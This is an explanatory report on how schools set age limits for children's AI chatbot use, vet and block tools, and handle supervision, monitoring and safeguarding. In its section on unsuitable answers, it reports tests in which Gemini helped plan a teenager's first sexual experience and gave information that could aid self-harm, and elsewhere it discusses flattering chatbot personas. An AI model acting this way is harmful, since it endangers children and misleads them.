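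A child can still use the same model through another company's product. Anthropic lets organisations build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, comply with children's privacy law and tell users they are dealing with an AI. It justified the exception by citing the benefits of tutoring and test preparation. Jiang calls Gemini the only AI chatbot open to pupils of all ages in schools, but this is probably true only among the large suppliers' own chatbots.

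For a US child, the terms work out as follows:

| Account | Aged 10 | Aged 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, school account | Yes, if the school allows it | Yes, if the school allows it |
| Copilot, school account | No | Yes, if the school allows it |
| Copilot, personal account | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT, personal account | No | Yes, in the teen version, with a parent's permission |
| Claude, personal account | No | No |
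| Another company's app built on one of these models | Depends on the app | Depends on the app |

### Where 13 comes from

The age limit of 13 comes from COPPA, which protects only children under that age. The limit was a political compromise in 1998. Edward Markey, who sponsored the bill in the House of Representatives, told the Wall Street Journal in 2019 that he had wanted 16 and had thought 13 too young even then. Internet companies opposed a higher age, as did some civil liberties groups, which feared that teenagers would need a parent's permission to look for help with abuse or advice about contraception.

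Children's development played some part. The FTC explains that younger children are especially vulnerable to marketers and may not understand what happens to their information. That is a reason to protect a ten-year-old from data collection by 1990s websites, but it has little bearing on whether she can judge a chatbot's answer or will rely on it too much.

COPPA does not forbid children under 13 from using online services, but the parental consent it requires makes them expensive to serve. The cheapest option for a general-purpose service is to ban them in its terms. Parents and teachers then read the ban as a judgement about maturity, like the age rating on a film.

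Suppliers' own documents support this reading. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, written for companies that build products on its models, tells them not to process the personal data of under-13s unless they set up "zero data retention", which means that OpenAI does not store the messages. OpenAI also asks for extra safeguards for all minors, but the condition specific to under-13s concerns storage. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for Students 13+* (jseghersMSFT, 2025), a post on Microsoft's education blog, gives compliance with COPPA and FERPA as the reason schools must fill in the age field. When Google dropped its minimum age of 13, its announcement offered data protections and content rules but cited no research on whether younger children were ready.

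### Age rules from UNESCO and national governments

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, urged countries to set an age limit of at least 13 for "independent conversations" with generative AI in its *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, published in September 2023. It traced the number to COPPA and to ChatGPT's terms, and noted that many commentators found it too low. A school that cites both UNESCO and its supplier's terms does not have two independent sources for 13, because both draw on the same American law.

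China sets limits by stage of schooling. Guidelines its education ministry released in May 2025 bar primary pupils, roughly aged 6 to 12, from using open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it in class. Lower secondary pupils may explore the reasoning in AI-generated content, and upper secondary pupils may use the tools for inquiry projects. This is closer to a developmental rule than anything in the suppliers' terms, because pupils may do more as they move up the school.

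UNESCO and China are both concerned with children using chatbots alone. Neither objects to a teacher typing a class's questions into a chatbot and discussing the answers, so a club that bans AI for under-13s because of UNESCO has a stricter rule than UNESCO proposed.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. Children aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their own data if the supplier's explanation is clear enough for them to understand. Italy had already set its age of digital consent at 14 in 2018, so this limit too is largely a privacy rule extended from websites to AI. A ten-year-old whose parents consent may use any AI tool whose supplier allows it.

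Content rules increasingly set the age limit at 18. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots and other services to keep sexual material and content that encourages self-harm from under-18s. They don't determine whether a 12-year-old may use a chatbot to study science.

### The case for starting later, and the evidence for any particular age

People who want children to start using AI tools later than the suppliers allow worry about basic skills. A nine-year-old who has a chatbot write her paragraphs may never learn to write one, and she lacks the knowledge to spot a bad one, whereas an adult has usually done enough writing to judge the result. The worry is reasonable, but the experiments that test it most directly have mostly used older pupils and university students, so they do not establish the effect on nine-year-olds.

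The argument also supports limits tied to particular skills better than it supports an age limit. It is a reason to keep a child from using a chatbot for her writing until she can write, but a much weaker reason to stop her from using one to quiz her on the planets.

The other concern is trust, since children may believe or confide in a system that talks like a person as if it were one. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested this in 2018 with an old conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. The others in this version were a group of small robots. Adults did not follow them, but children aged 7 to 9 got 87% right alone and 75% right when the robots answered wrongly beside them. About three quarters of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

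A 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues is more useful for setting an age because it compared children aged 9, 12 and 15. The 90 children talked and played with a robot called Robovie until an experimenter put it in a closet over its objections. Most of them thought that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children, but more than half of them still saw Robovie as something like a person. Hidden operators controlled the robot, so it conversed far better than other machines of the time, and perhaps more like a modern chatbot.

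These studies support more caution with younger children, but not an age limit of 13 specifically. Vollmer's study has no data between age 9 and adulthood, and in Kahn's the belief fades gradually and is still common at 15. The ability to check sources also develops late, if at all. When Stanford researchers showed more than 3,000 American high school pupils an anonymous video that claimed to show voter fraud in the US, about half called it strong evidence, although the footage came from Russia.

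Direct evidence for an age threshold would need a study that gave children of several ages the same chatbot, withheld it from similar children and followed both groups for years. Nobody appears to have published one, and the chatbot would have changed several times before the results came in. Without such a study, minimum ages of 12 and 15 fit the research about equally well. Institutions still need a number, and they can reasonably pick one for convenience as long as they don't present it as a scientific finding.

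### Readiness instead of age

Shameka Joyner, an elementary school principal in Cumberland County, North Carolina, who previously ran a middle school, told Jiang that schools deciding which pupils get tools such as Gemini should consider cognitive ability and academic skills as well as age. This approach fits the research better than an age limit alone. A class of 11-year-olds includes some who read like 14-year-olds and some who read like 8-year-olds, and a chatbot's long, confident answers will suit some of them much better than others.

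Under her approach, though, access depends on academic skill, so the strongest pupils get the tools first, and a struggling reader who might gain most from a patient explanation waits longest. Parents will also ask why the child at the next desk has an account and theirs does not, which is harder to explain than an age limit. And skill cannot override the law or the supplier's terms, so an unusually able ten-year-old still can't have Copilot at school.

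Teachers have to be ready too. Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, told Jiang that Gemini was turned off at his school because the teachers as a whole had not been trained in it, although nearly all his pupils could already use it on their phones. His pupils meet both Google's and Microsoft's age requirements, so an age limit would not have helped him decide.

Joyner's approach works best where staff know the children well, as when a teacher has reading scores and a year of marked work to go on. A volunteer at a holiday camp may have met the group that morning, and would find it much easier to fairly apply a plain age limit, with the leader typing the questions for anyone below it.

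## How a tool is approved, and how unapproved AI is kept out

A chatbot that allows pupils of a certain age may still handle their data badly or teach them nothing, so institutions vet tools before children may use them. New York City publishes its procedure in some detail, which makes it a useful example of what a large school district checks and what it leaves out.

### New York's review, step by step

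Teachers in New York City cannot apply for approval of an AI tool themselves. Only principals, superintendents and senior central officials can file a request, according to the New York City Department of Education's *Data Privacy and Security Compliance Process*, an undated description of rules that took effect in July 2023. They file it in the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), and the city now uses that name for the whole review. The bulletin *September 2025* (2025) advises school staff to check the product's status on ERMA's compliance list first and, if it isn't there, to work with the supplier on a request.

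After that, the supplier does most of the work. It signs the data agreement that state law requires, promising to collect as little information about pupils as it can. If the supplier is to blame for a breach, it pays the cost of telling parents. The agreement has four attachments. In one, the supplier describes the product and lists every item of data it needs. In another, it sets out its security plan, including how it trains its staff, which subcontractors it uses and what happens to the data when the contract ends. The question about subcontractors matters most for AI, because a truthful answer would reveal the larger AI company behind a small homework app. In a third, the supplier answers questions for parents about its practices, and the city publishes the answers. The supplier has to include the fourth attachment but leave it blank.

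The supplier then has up to 30 days to complete a security questionnaire. The school system's security staff assess the answers and follow up on them. The city's technology office separately reviews cloud software, checking who can access the data and how the software manages it. The school may not use the product during any of these steps. Free products go through the same process as paid ones, which is sensible because keen teachers are most likely to come across free apps.

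Parents can read the published answers, though they may not learn much. In one New York City Department of Education entry, the supplier says of storage that a subcontractor such as Amazon's cloud service hosts the data. The department explains in *Related Services Providers* that parents have to ask the principal which products their child's school uses. A club leader in another city could also look up an app in the published answers, but the agreement behind them would not protect her group.

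ERMA covers only data privacy and security, and none of the published steps involves a reviewer using the product. New York City Public Schools say they are committed to building the capacity to evaluate algorithmic bias, equity and whether a tool helps children learn, among other things. Until they do, a writing tool that marks down children who are still learning English could get through ERMA, and so could a maths tutor that gives wrong answers.

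Some parents think even the privacy check is weak. BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026), a post by a civic technology group, quotes the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, which called the city's vetting "a series of boxes which vendors are merely asked to check off". The review does depend heavily on suppliers' descriptions of themselves, though the criticism is a little unfair to the security staff who follow up on the questionnaires. The coalition also reported that the department would not say which AI products schools were already using, citing non-disclosure agreements with suppliers. BetaNYC points out that the city had named seven of the department's AI tools in another public report.

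In September 2026 the city announced a broader review of every tool in the system. According to BetaNYC, it will bar any that is not "mission-critical to learning", and its criteria include prior research and evidence of a tool's effect on teaching. The city will probably struggle to apply these criteria well while it is still building the capacity to judge effectiveness. It approved five pilot tools for high schools, partly because they had passed ERMA and partly on teaching grounds, such as whether pupils do their own thinking. Leonie Haimson, a New York privacy campaigner, objected to approved tools, including the pilots, in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools* (2026).

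### England's standards and the Student-First policy

England's Department for Education concentrates on how a product behaves. Its *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for AI used in schools and colleges. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and revised them on 19 January 2026, adding standards on children's thinking and emotional development. More than 1,000 pupils took part in school discussions during the revision, according to the slide deck *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

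Under the standards, a homework chatbot should by default start with a hint or a partial step, ask the pupil to try, and show a complete solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also record how often pupils try to get it to do the work for them.

The standards on emotional development are unusually specific. Products should avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or cartoon characters that make the software seem like a person, except in short exercises such as role play in a language lesson. They should not flatter pupils. They should have time limits that pupils cannot get round, and only a teacher or administrator should be able to restart a session after it ends. Filters against harmful content have to keep working through long conversations, in several languages, despite common misspellings, and when a pupil logs in to a school account on her own phone.

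Suppliers must also follow a copyright rule that goes further than privacy law. A pupil owns the copyright in her essay, so the supplier needs a parent's permission before training a model on it. Removing her name might solve the privacy problem, but the supplier would still need permission.

The English standards are weak on enforcement because they are guidance, and the department makes suppliers responsible for assuring that their products comply. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that produces lesson materials, assessed its own tools and reported the result in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. Oak may well be right, but its assistant, Aila, helps teachers plan lessons, and the standards on full answers and human-like behaviour apply to products that pupils use. A school that buys a chatbot for pupils needs to ask about those standards in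 particular.

Much of the wording is also open to interpretation. Filters must work "effectively and reliably", but the department does not say what failure rate would count as unreliable. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the university and the department are collecting examples to show what the standards mean in practice.

American campaigners have drafted stricter criteria in the *Student-First AI Policy*, a model that local school districts can adopt. It requires independent evidence that a product meets standards for safety, privacy and efficacy before pupils may use it. The Parabola Center, a law and policy charity, wrote it with the Critical Internet Studies Institute and Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. They consulted teachers' unions and parents' groups. The Parabola Center's director, Shaleen Title, presented the policy in November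 as a way for school communities to vet AI products, as Wintersmith and Rath (2026) reported in *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*.

The drafters would like districts to ban AI tools first and vet them later. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) proposes a five-year ban with two exceptions, and the Student-First policy is meant for the longer term. They insist on independent evidence because suppliers often claim to have guardrails without outside data to support this. They also suggest that parents ask whether a district publishes its contracts, and how it justifies any standards lower than the drafters' own.

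They accept that their standards are high. A proper study of learning can take a school year, and the supplier may have replaced the underlying model before the study ends. Few small companies could pay for one study, let alone one for each new model. A district that adopted the policy now might find that hardly any products qualified, which some of the policy's supporters would probably welcome.

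### One homework chatbot, three verdicts

A small company makes Pip, a hypothetical maths homework chatbot for 14-year-olds. It sends pupils' questions to a larger AI company, which it names in its paperwork, and neither company trains AI on them. It encrypts the data and deletes every chat each summer. On screen, Pip is a cartoon owl that says things like "I think you're a natural at this!" A "Show me" button brings up the full solution. The company's evidence that Pip works is its own survey, in which most pupils said they found it helpful.

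Pip would probably get through ERMA, because its data practices are good and the review wouldn't consider the owl. New York classes still couldn't use it in 2026–27. The city has limited high school pupils' use of AI to the five pilots and tools for career courses. One of the pilots, Edia, is also a maths tool, but the city allows it only for practice in class, not for homework.

Pip falls short of the English standards. Its button gives away answers before the pupil has tried, its owl suggests a person, and its praise is flattery. The company could fix all of these fairly quickly. But the standards alone would not stop a school from buying the original version, and a school that relied on the company's word might never notice the faults.

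Under the Student-First policy, Pip fails for lack of evidence, and removing the owl would not change that. The company ran the survey itself, and pupils who like a tool haven't necessarily learned anything from it.

| | Pip as first built | After a redesign | After a redesign and a good independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ERMA review | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
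| English product safety standards | Falls short on answers, persona and flattery | Could meet them | Could meet them |
| Student-First AI Policy | Fails, no independent evidence | Fails, no independent evidence | Could pass, if the evidence covers safety and privacy as well as learning |

The Student-First policy differs from ERMA in more than strictness, because a chatbot with excellent trial results could still fail in New York if its maker refused to sign the data agreement. A school without a security department can't repeat ERMA, but it can read the contract and then spend half an hour trying to get Pip to do the homework. That would expose most of the problems the English standards are meant to catch. It is much harder to find out whether Pip improves anyone's maths, and no school can do that by trying the tool out.

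This is a good argument for checking evidence above the district level. *Preparing Our Schools*, from the US education policy group ExcelinEd, proposes that suppliers either meet the evidence standards in federal education law or accept contracts that tie payment to pupils' results. New tools could go through state-run trials with an outside evaluation and a parental opt-out. The federal standards have four levels, and the lowest requires only a research-based reason to expect benefits and a plan to study the effects, so the strength of the requirement depends heavily on the level a state chooses. *Setting Real Standards for AI in Schools*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, proposes a federal certificate for any AI product that districts buy with federal money. Either scheme would spare thousands of districts from vetting the same chatbot separately.

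### How AI gets in without approval

Vetting starts with a request, and nobody files one for a feature added to software the school has used for years. In August 2026, for example, Google added a Gemini tab to Classroom, which Google says more than 150 million pupils and teachers use. Pupils can use the tab to turn course materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, get help with maths and writing assignments, and generate images.

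Google announced the change in a blog post in June. Jiang reported that Google says this gave schools time to prepare and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. Both points are true, but the notice period ran through the American summer holidays. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal whose school had Gemini turned off, learned of the change from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that staff normally get time to evaluate a new feature before deciding whether to use it, but this time districts had to decide almost immediately.

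Google's tab could have put a general chatbot beside every assignment in a district that had allowed only Gemini Notebook. The district's decision about which lessons AI belonged in would no longer hold, because pupils would not have to leave the page where they do their work to use the chatbot. Google's better defence is that the tab went only to districts that had already accepted its AI for pupils in some form, and their earlier checks on data might still hold.

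The dispute is about the default setting. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Jiang that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". Microsoft supplies Copilot switched off for school pupils, so they get it only if their district turns it on. Districts that had already approved Google's chatbot got a bigger one without taking any further action.

Gemini can also be hard to turn off. Tammy Wincup, who runs the school online safety company Securly, compared the job to "whack-a-mole" because Gemini appears on several platforms and administrators have to track each one. She has a commercial interest in this claim because Securly sells products that help, but the number of platforms is easy to check.

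In England, a member of parliament asked in April 2026 whether schools and parents must be told about the AI in products such as Google's, and agree to it, before primary pupils get it. The minister, Olivia Bailey, said that schools should consider any use by pupils carefully and pointed to the product safety standards (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). Under those standards, suppliers should test new versions before release and state any change in a product's intended use, but schools don't get a veto. A district can get one by writing into its contract that new AI features must arrive switched off, though a small district may struggle to make a company of Google's size agree.

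### How blocking works in Los Angeles

A web filter is software that checks each address a pupil tries to open against a database. The company behind the filter sorts websites into categories such as gambling, games or AI tools, and an administrator picks which categories to block, so the school doesn't need to know the name of every chatbot. The filter makes mistakes when a site is uncategorised or in the wrong category. A new chatbot may have no category yet, and a translation site that a teacher relies on may be categorised as an AI tool.

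The Los Angeles school district uses a filter called Lightspeed to stop an estimated 378,000 pupils from opening any website or app in the AI category on its Chromebooks, and a similar tool covers its tablets, Dale (2026) reported for LAist. The ban applies for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its AI policies, according to Merod (2026) in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*. The block also applies on a home computer while a pupil is signed in to her district profile. Once she signs out, the district has no means or policy for stopping her from using AI for schoolwork on her own device. Lightspeed also records how long pupils use each app, to the second, and the district plans to show those figures to parents.

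Filtering websites by category does not work well for AI built into a permitted product, because a word processor and its writing assistant may share a web address. The administrator instead needs the supplier to provide a setting that turns the AI off. Google and Microsoft both provide one, but smaller suppliers may not.

If a product's AI features can't be turned off, the only sure way to keep them out of schools is to drop the product. New York told schools in September that it was discontinuing more than 38 classroom programs or turning off their AI features. BetaNYC names Amira, which listens to children read aloud, and products from the textbook publisher HMH. In October, Chalkbeat obtained a list of 38 products that officials said broke the policy (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). One was a chatbot that the education department had built, and some companies argued that their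 products did not belong on the list. Disputes like these are likely wherever a rule depends on whether a program contains generative AI, because a reading program can use it for one small feature. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, supported the policy but asked who would check whether products comply, and whether schools would have to do it after the fact.

### What blocking misses

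Search is the biggest gap in keeping unapproved AI out. A school can hardly block Google Search as an AI tool, so its AI summaries reach pupils even in Los Angeles. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* noted that Gemini can also appear when pupils search on school Chromebooks.

New York has tried to go further, but Google plans to withdraw Search from schools that leave its AI off. In November, Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused the company of using its monopoly power to force AI into schools (Gould 2026, *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*). By 3 December, the city was using workarounds to block Google's AI on pupils' devices and considering other search engines (Zimmer 2026, *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?*). A district that uses Google's laptops, classroom software and search engine can change any one of them, but changing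 all three mid-year would be hard.

Built-in assistants, such as the layout suggestions in Canva and PowerPoint, are harder still to identify. Victor Lee told Klein that the predictive text in some email and messaging programs now runs on generative AI. A pupil who lets such a program finish her sentence is using generative AI, probably without knowing it. She may also copy facts from a web page that its owner generated with a chatbot and didn't label. A school can't filter out such pages by category, because they are on ordinary websites. Lessons on checking sources would help more.

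Filters on a school's network and laptops have no effect on a phone using mobile data. Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers found that many already get round blocks by switching devices. Banning phones during the day makes a school's filters much more effective in lessons, but the school can't ban them in the evening. So if a teacher needs to know that a pupil wrote an essay without AI, the pupil has to write it in class.

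## Supervision and safeguarding when a child uses AI

Many AI policies let children use an approved tool "under supervision" without defining the phrase. It covers a teacher who types every question herself and, on a generous reading, one who sets a chatbot task for homework and never sees what the children wrote. The second teacher is far less likely to notice a bad answer or a frightened child.

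### What the adult can see and do

| Arrangement | What the adult sees | What the adult can do |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher types and shows the answers to the class | Every question and answer | Read an answer before showing it, correct it, or stop |
| Pupils use the tool on school devices while the teacher walks round | A few screens at a time | Step in when she happens to notice something |
| Pupils use an activity the teacher made, which saves transcripts for her | Everything, if she reads it, usually afterwards | Write the chatbot's instructions, close the activity, follow up with a pupil |
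| A pupil uses a school account alone | Usually nothing, though an administrator may be able to find the transcript | Switch the tool off |
| A pupil uses a personal account alone | Nothing | Talk about whatever the pupil chooses to show |

Walking round the room is weaker supervision than it looks. In a 20-minute task with 28 pupils, a teacher who did nothing but look at screens would have about 43 seconds for each child. Saved transcripts let the teacher check each pupil's whole conversation, but if each pupil sends 15 messages, the teacher has 420 to read for one lesson, plus the replies.

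A teacher also needs to know whether pupils can leave the activity. In Gemini, she can share a "Gem", a version of the chatbot with her own instructions, but pupils can switch to the ordinary chatbot at any time, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Google stores the transcripts in Google Vault, an archive that administrators can search but teachers can't. An administrator needs a reason to look.

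Common Sense Media recommends no AI for children under 6, direct supervision from 6 to 12, and independent use from 13 only with clear rules, teaching about responsible use and regular check-ins. If "direct" means that an adult can step in during the conversation, a class of 11-year-olds could use only the first two arrangements, and the second would work only with a small group.

### Unsuitable answers

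The same assessment, published in January 2026, rated the school version of Gemini "high risk" overall. The testers used accounts marked as under 18. They tried short questions and long conversations on mental health, sex, drugs and homework, as well as teachers' tasks such as grading.

Gemini refused some questions about sex and answered others in detail. In one conversation it helped plan a teenager's first sexual experience. It sometimes undercut its own warnings. For example, it advised against staying up all night, then suggested how to use caffeine. Its answers averaged an 11th-grade reading level, too hard for most pupils.

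It did better on ordinary schoolwork, where its maths and basic science were generally accurate. It also broke down obvious stereotypes and ended conversations that it classed as unsafe. Common Sense Media rated its handling of data "low risk", so a district that checked only privacy could reasonably have approved it.

The assessment shows that these failures can happen but gives little idea of how often, because it relies on examples and on words like "sometimes" and "numerous cases" instead of counting the conversations that went wrong. Adults who set out to find failures will find more than pupils doing ordinary classwork would. Google also updates its models often, so some of the faults may have gone since January.

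The assessment contains no reply from Google. In September, Jiang reported Google's general case that the Gemini tab in Google Classroom grounds pupils' work in their course materials and follows effective teaching practice and online safety measures. That may be true of the tab, but it does not address the findings on the chatbot itself, which pupils can also use for other purposes.

The AI answers in Google Search may be worse. Torney (2026), in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, reports that Common Sense Media also tested these answers and gave them its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk". They failed in all five categories of severe harm, including missed suicide risk. Teachers who tell pupils to look something up should therefore expect to supervise their searches too.

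### Children who confide in a chatbot

Some children tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93% said the advice helped. That figure measures satisfaction, so an unhappy teenager could also rate a reply as helpful when it simply agreed with them.

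Common Sense Media tested Gemini on common mental health problems, from anxiety to psychosis. Gemini caught some clear signs of crisis in short chats but lost track in longer ones. When it did raise a concern, it dropped the subject once the tester wrote that "there's nothing wrong with me". In one test it responded properly to a statement about self-harm, but in the next exchange it gave information that could have helped a pupil to self-harm.

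Administrators cannot switch off emotional conversations in Gemini without switching off Gemini altogether. Common Sense Media thinks they should be able to, because schools have counsellors who know the pupils. A counsellor is better, but the average American school counsellor is responsible for more than 300 pupils, and many of them start typing after the counsellor has gone home. A chatbot that refused to discuss emotions could turn a child away just as she asked for help. It seems better for the chatbot to reply briefly and kindly, give a helpline number and alert a named adult at the school than to refuse or attempt lengthy therapy. But Common Sense Media could not establish how, or whether, Gemini passes worrying conversations to school staff as they happen.

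### Attachment to companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are built to act as a friend, confidant or source of emotional support, so users are meant to become attached to them. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion at least once, though the definition was broad enough that some were probably thinking of ordinary chatbots.

Vulnerable children seem to rely on chatbots more than other children do. In the British survey behind Internet Matters' *Me, Myself and AI* (2025), 35% of the children who used chatbots said it was like talking to a friend, compared with 50% among vulnerable children. Almost a quarter of the vulnerable children used them because they had nobody else to talk to. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether lonely children seek out chatbots or chatbots make children lonelier.

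Some parents allege that chatbots encouraged or enabled their children's suicides. The FTC responded in September 2025 by asking large technology companies how they protect children who use companion-style chatbots (Prothero, 2025). Character.AI, a well-known companion service, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. China went further in April 2026 and prohibited services that simulate friends, relatives or romantic partners for minors, according to Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026).

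Schools have little reason to allow companion chatbots, and New York bans them for pupils of every age. Filters can block the well-known ones. A general chatbot that acts as a lonely child's friend is harder to deal with, but Gemini consistently told testers that it was a computer and refused romantic role-play. Children form most of these attachments on phones in their bedrooms, so schools can do little except teach them how these products work and notice who is withdrawing from friends.

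### Photographs of children

A camp leader who uploads a group photograph to an AI tool to turn it into a cartoon sends every child's face to the supplier, though she probably harms nobody. A simple rule against uploading pictures of identifiable children covers this.

Deliberate alteration is much more serious. "Nudification" apps can turn an ordinary photograph, such as one from social media, into a fake nude. According to Our Safer Schools (2026), one in five reports of nude images of young people now involves faked or altered content, and 99% of nude deepfakes online show women or girls. The first figure covers only reported cases, so it doesn't measure how many children are affected.

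Supervising a classroom chatbot does little to prevent fake nudes of pupils, because the pupil who makes one will use his own phone and another service. The school's role is mostly to respond. English guidance treats a fake nude of a pupil in the same way as a real one, and staff should not copy or forward it, even as evidence, because that can be a crime. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Schools can also reduce the supply of photos that can be misused by keeping large, clear portraits of pupils off their public websites.

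### What 1.2 million conversations contained

Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) comes closer than surveys or tests to showing what pupils type on an ordinary school day. It covers the conversations of 116,950 pupils on school devices in 1,312 US districts between 1 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Securly sells the monitoring product that collected the data, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers.

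About 20% of the 1.2 million conversations broke a district's rules at least once, so the software blocked or redirected a request. In 94.6% of those conversations, the pupil was trying to get schoolwork done. Securly gives the example of a pasted multiple-choice question about Puritanism. Sexual content accounted for 0.9% of the rule-breaking conversations, or roughly 2,200.

Separately, the software flagged 24,174 prompts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Securly describes this as about 2% of prompts, but the 2% comes from dividing flagged prompts by conversations. A conversation usually contains several prompts, so the share of prompts must be lower. However, the flags came only from districts that had bought the alert service, and if some had not, the rate in the districts using it would be higher. The 2% is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

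*Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) describes two plainly genuine safeguarding concerns. One pupil asked for help writing an email to tell their mother about suicidal thoughts, and another asked an AI tool about methods of suicide. Securly identified both pupils to their districts.

Klein also reports that Securly flagged only 0.4% of pupils' web searches. Children may reveal more in a conversation than in a search box. The newer system may also raise more false alarms, since the company has had years to tune its alerts on searches. Its chief executive said it was too early to explain the gap.

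An update, Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), found much the same overall rate but breaks it down by tool, with about 43 flags per 1,000 conversations for ChatGPT, 12 for Gemini and 2 for Securly's own chatbot. Pupils probably take personal matters to ChatGPT and do set tasks in a chatbot their teacher has opened for them, so the gap does not show that ChatGPT is 20 times as dangerous as Securly's product. Neither analysis reports how many alerts turned out to be justified.

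### How monitoring software raises an alert

Monitoring software scans what pupils type on a school device or in a school account. Simple systems look for listed words, while newer ones classify whole passages, which should help them tell "this homework is killing me" from a threat. Smoothwall, a British supplier, says in *Making AI safer for students* that its software analyses keystrokes. In principle, that can capture words a pupil deletes before sending.

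The alert then has to reach a person. Some systems send it straight to a dashboard or an inbox at the school, while Smoothwall employs moderators around the clock. At Gaggle, an American company, software flags worrying text and employees review it before they contact the school. In an emergency they telephone, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the child. A police visit may save a life, but it may also badly frighten a family over something harmless, such as a song lyric.

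False alarms are common where anyone has counted them. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the monitoring software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of the alerts came from homework. One district is limited evidence, but a high rate of false alarms is plausible because pupils write about war, grief and *Romeo and Juliet*. Missed cases are harder to count because the software does not record what it fails to recognise.

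Gaggle monitors about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. Its alerts often helped counsellors reach pupils who might otherwise have struggled in silence, but monitoring also outed some LGBTQ+ pupils and damaged trust in staff. It also creates records of pupils' private writing that a district can release by accident. In response to the reporters' records request, the school district in Vancouver, Washington, mistakenly sent them almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents.

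Monitoring has a greater effect on pupils who depend on a school laptop, because they are monitored at home too, while a pupil with her own laptop can write a diary that nobody scans. A child who learns that the school reads everything may also stop writing things down, or move to a phone, where she can use a companion chatbot without the school seeing. These are reasons to keep monitoring narrow. A school can limit alerts to danger, leaving out swearing and sexuality, restrict who may read them, delete them on a schedule and tell pupils plainly that they exist.

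### The duties in England's statutory guidance

*Keeping children safe in education 2026* (Department for Education, 2026), which staff usually call KCSIE, is the statutory safeguarding guidance for schools and colleges in England. It came into force on 1 September. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice that staff follow unless they have good reason not to.

In the online safety chapter of the 2026 version, the Department for Education now counts harmful interaction with generative AI that simulates another user as a "contact" risk, alongside grooming by adults. Making or sharing explicit images, including AI-generated ones, is a "conduct" risk. *Keeping children safe in the age of AI*, a guide from the law firm HCR Law, adds that school policies should cover emotional dependence on AI tools.

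Governors should make sure that the school has appropriate filtering and monitoring. A named senior leader should review both at least once every academic year, with IT support and the designated safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection. The review should include recorded checks on all internet-connected devices in all relevant locations. *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), by the online safety charity SWGfL, points out that a school can no longer leave this work entirely to its technicians or an outside company.

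None of this requires a school to record keystrokes. The Department for Education lets each school decide what is appropriate, given its pupils' ages, the risks they face and the cost. A primary school where only teachers use chatbots can sensibly do less than a secondary school with 1,200 accounts. However, the online safety chapter sets no deadline for reading an alert, and the value of monitoring depends largely on how soon someone reads it.

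### One disclosure, traced

Suppose Ellie, a 13-year-old at school in England, types into the class chatbot during an English lesson that her stepfather hits her when her mother is at work. The best reply the chatbot can give would tell her that this is not her fault, urge her to tell an adult she trusts and give her the number of Childline, the children's helpline, but the reply itself would not alert an adult.

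If pupils use ordinary school accounts and the school doesn't monitor them, probably nobody learns what Ellie told the AI tool. The transcript is stored in an archive that her teacher can't open and the administrator has no reason to search. It may come to light months later, if the police or a social worker asks for records. In the meantime, Ellie may believe that she told the school and that it did nothing.

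If a child writes something worrying in an AI activity that saves transcripts, the teacher finds out when they read the transcript, which could be the same day or days later. The teacher's duty to act starts as soon as they have read it. The Department for Education expects staff to act on a concern immediately and take it to the safeguarding lead. If the lead is unavailable, staff should consider going to a senior colleague or taking advice from children's social care, the council service that protects children.

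With monitoring software, somebody could know by 10.25 if the software flags the message. Securly lists self-harm, bullying and violence as its alert categories, but not abuse at home. It would probably flag "He hits me" as violence, but it might miss "I hate it when he comes into my room", which would immediately worry a teacher who read it.

If the alert goes only to the safeguarding lead's email and she is teaching until noon, a warning that should take five minutes may take two hours to reach her. Smoothwall's *KCSIE 2026* (2026) says that the new guidance calls for reliable cover and suggests a confidential shared mailbox, which helps only if somebody is watching it. If Ellie had written at eleven on a Friday night, a school without round-the-clock reviewers might not have seen the alert until Monday.

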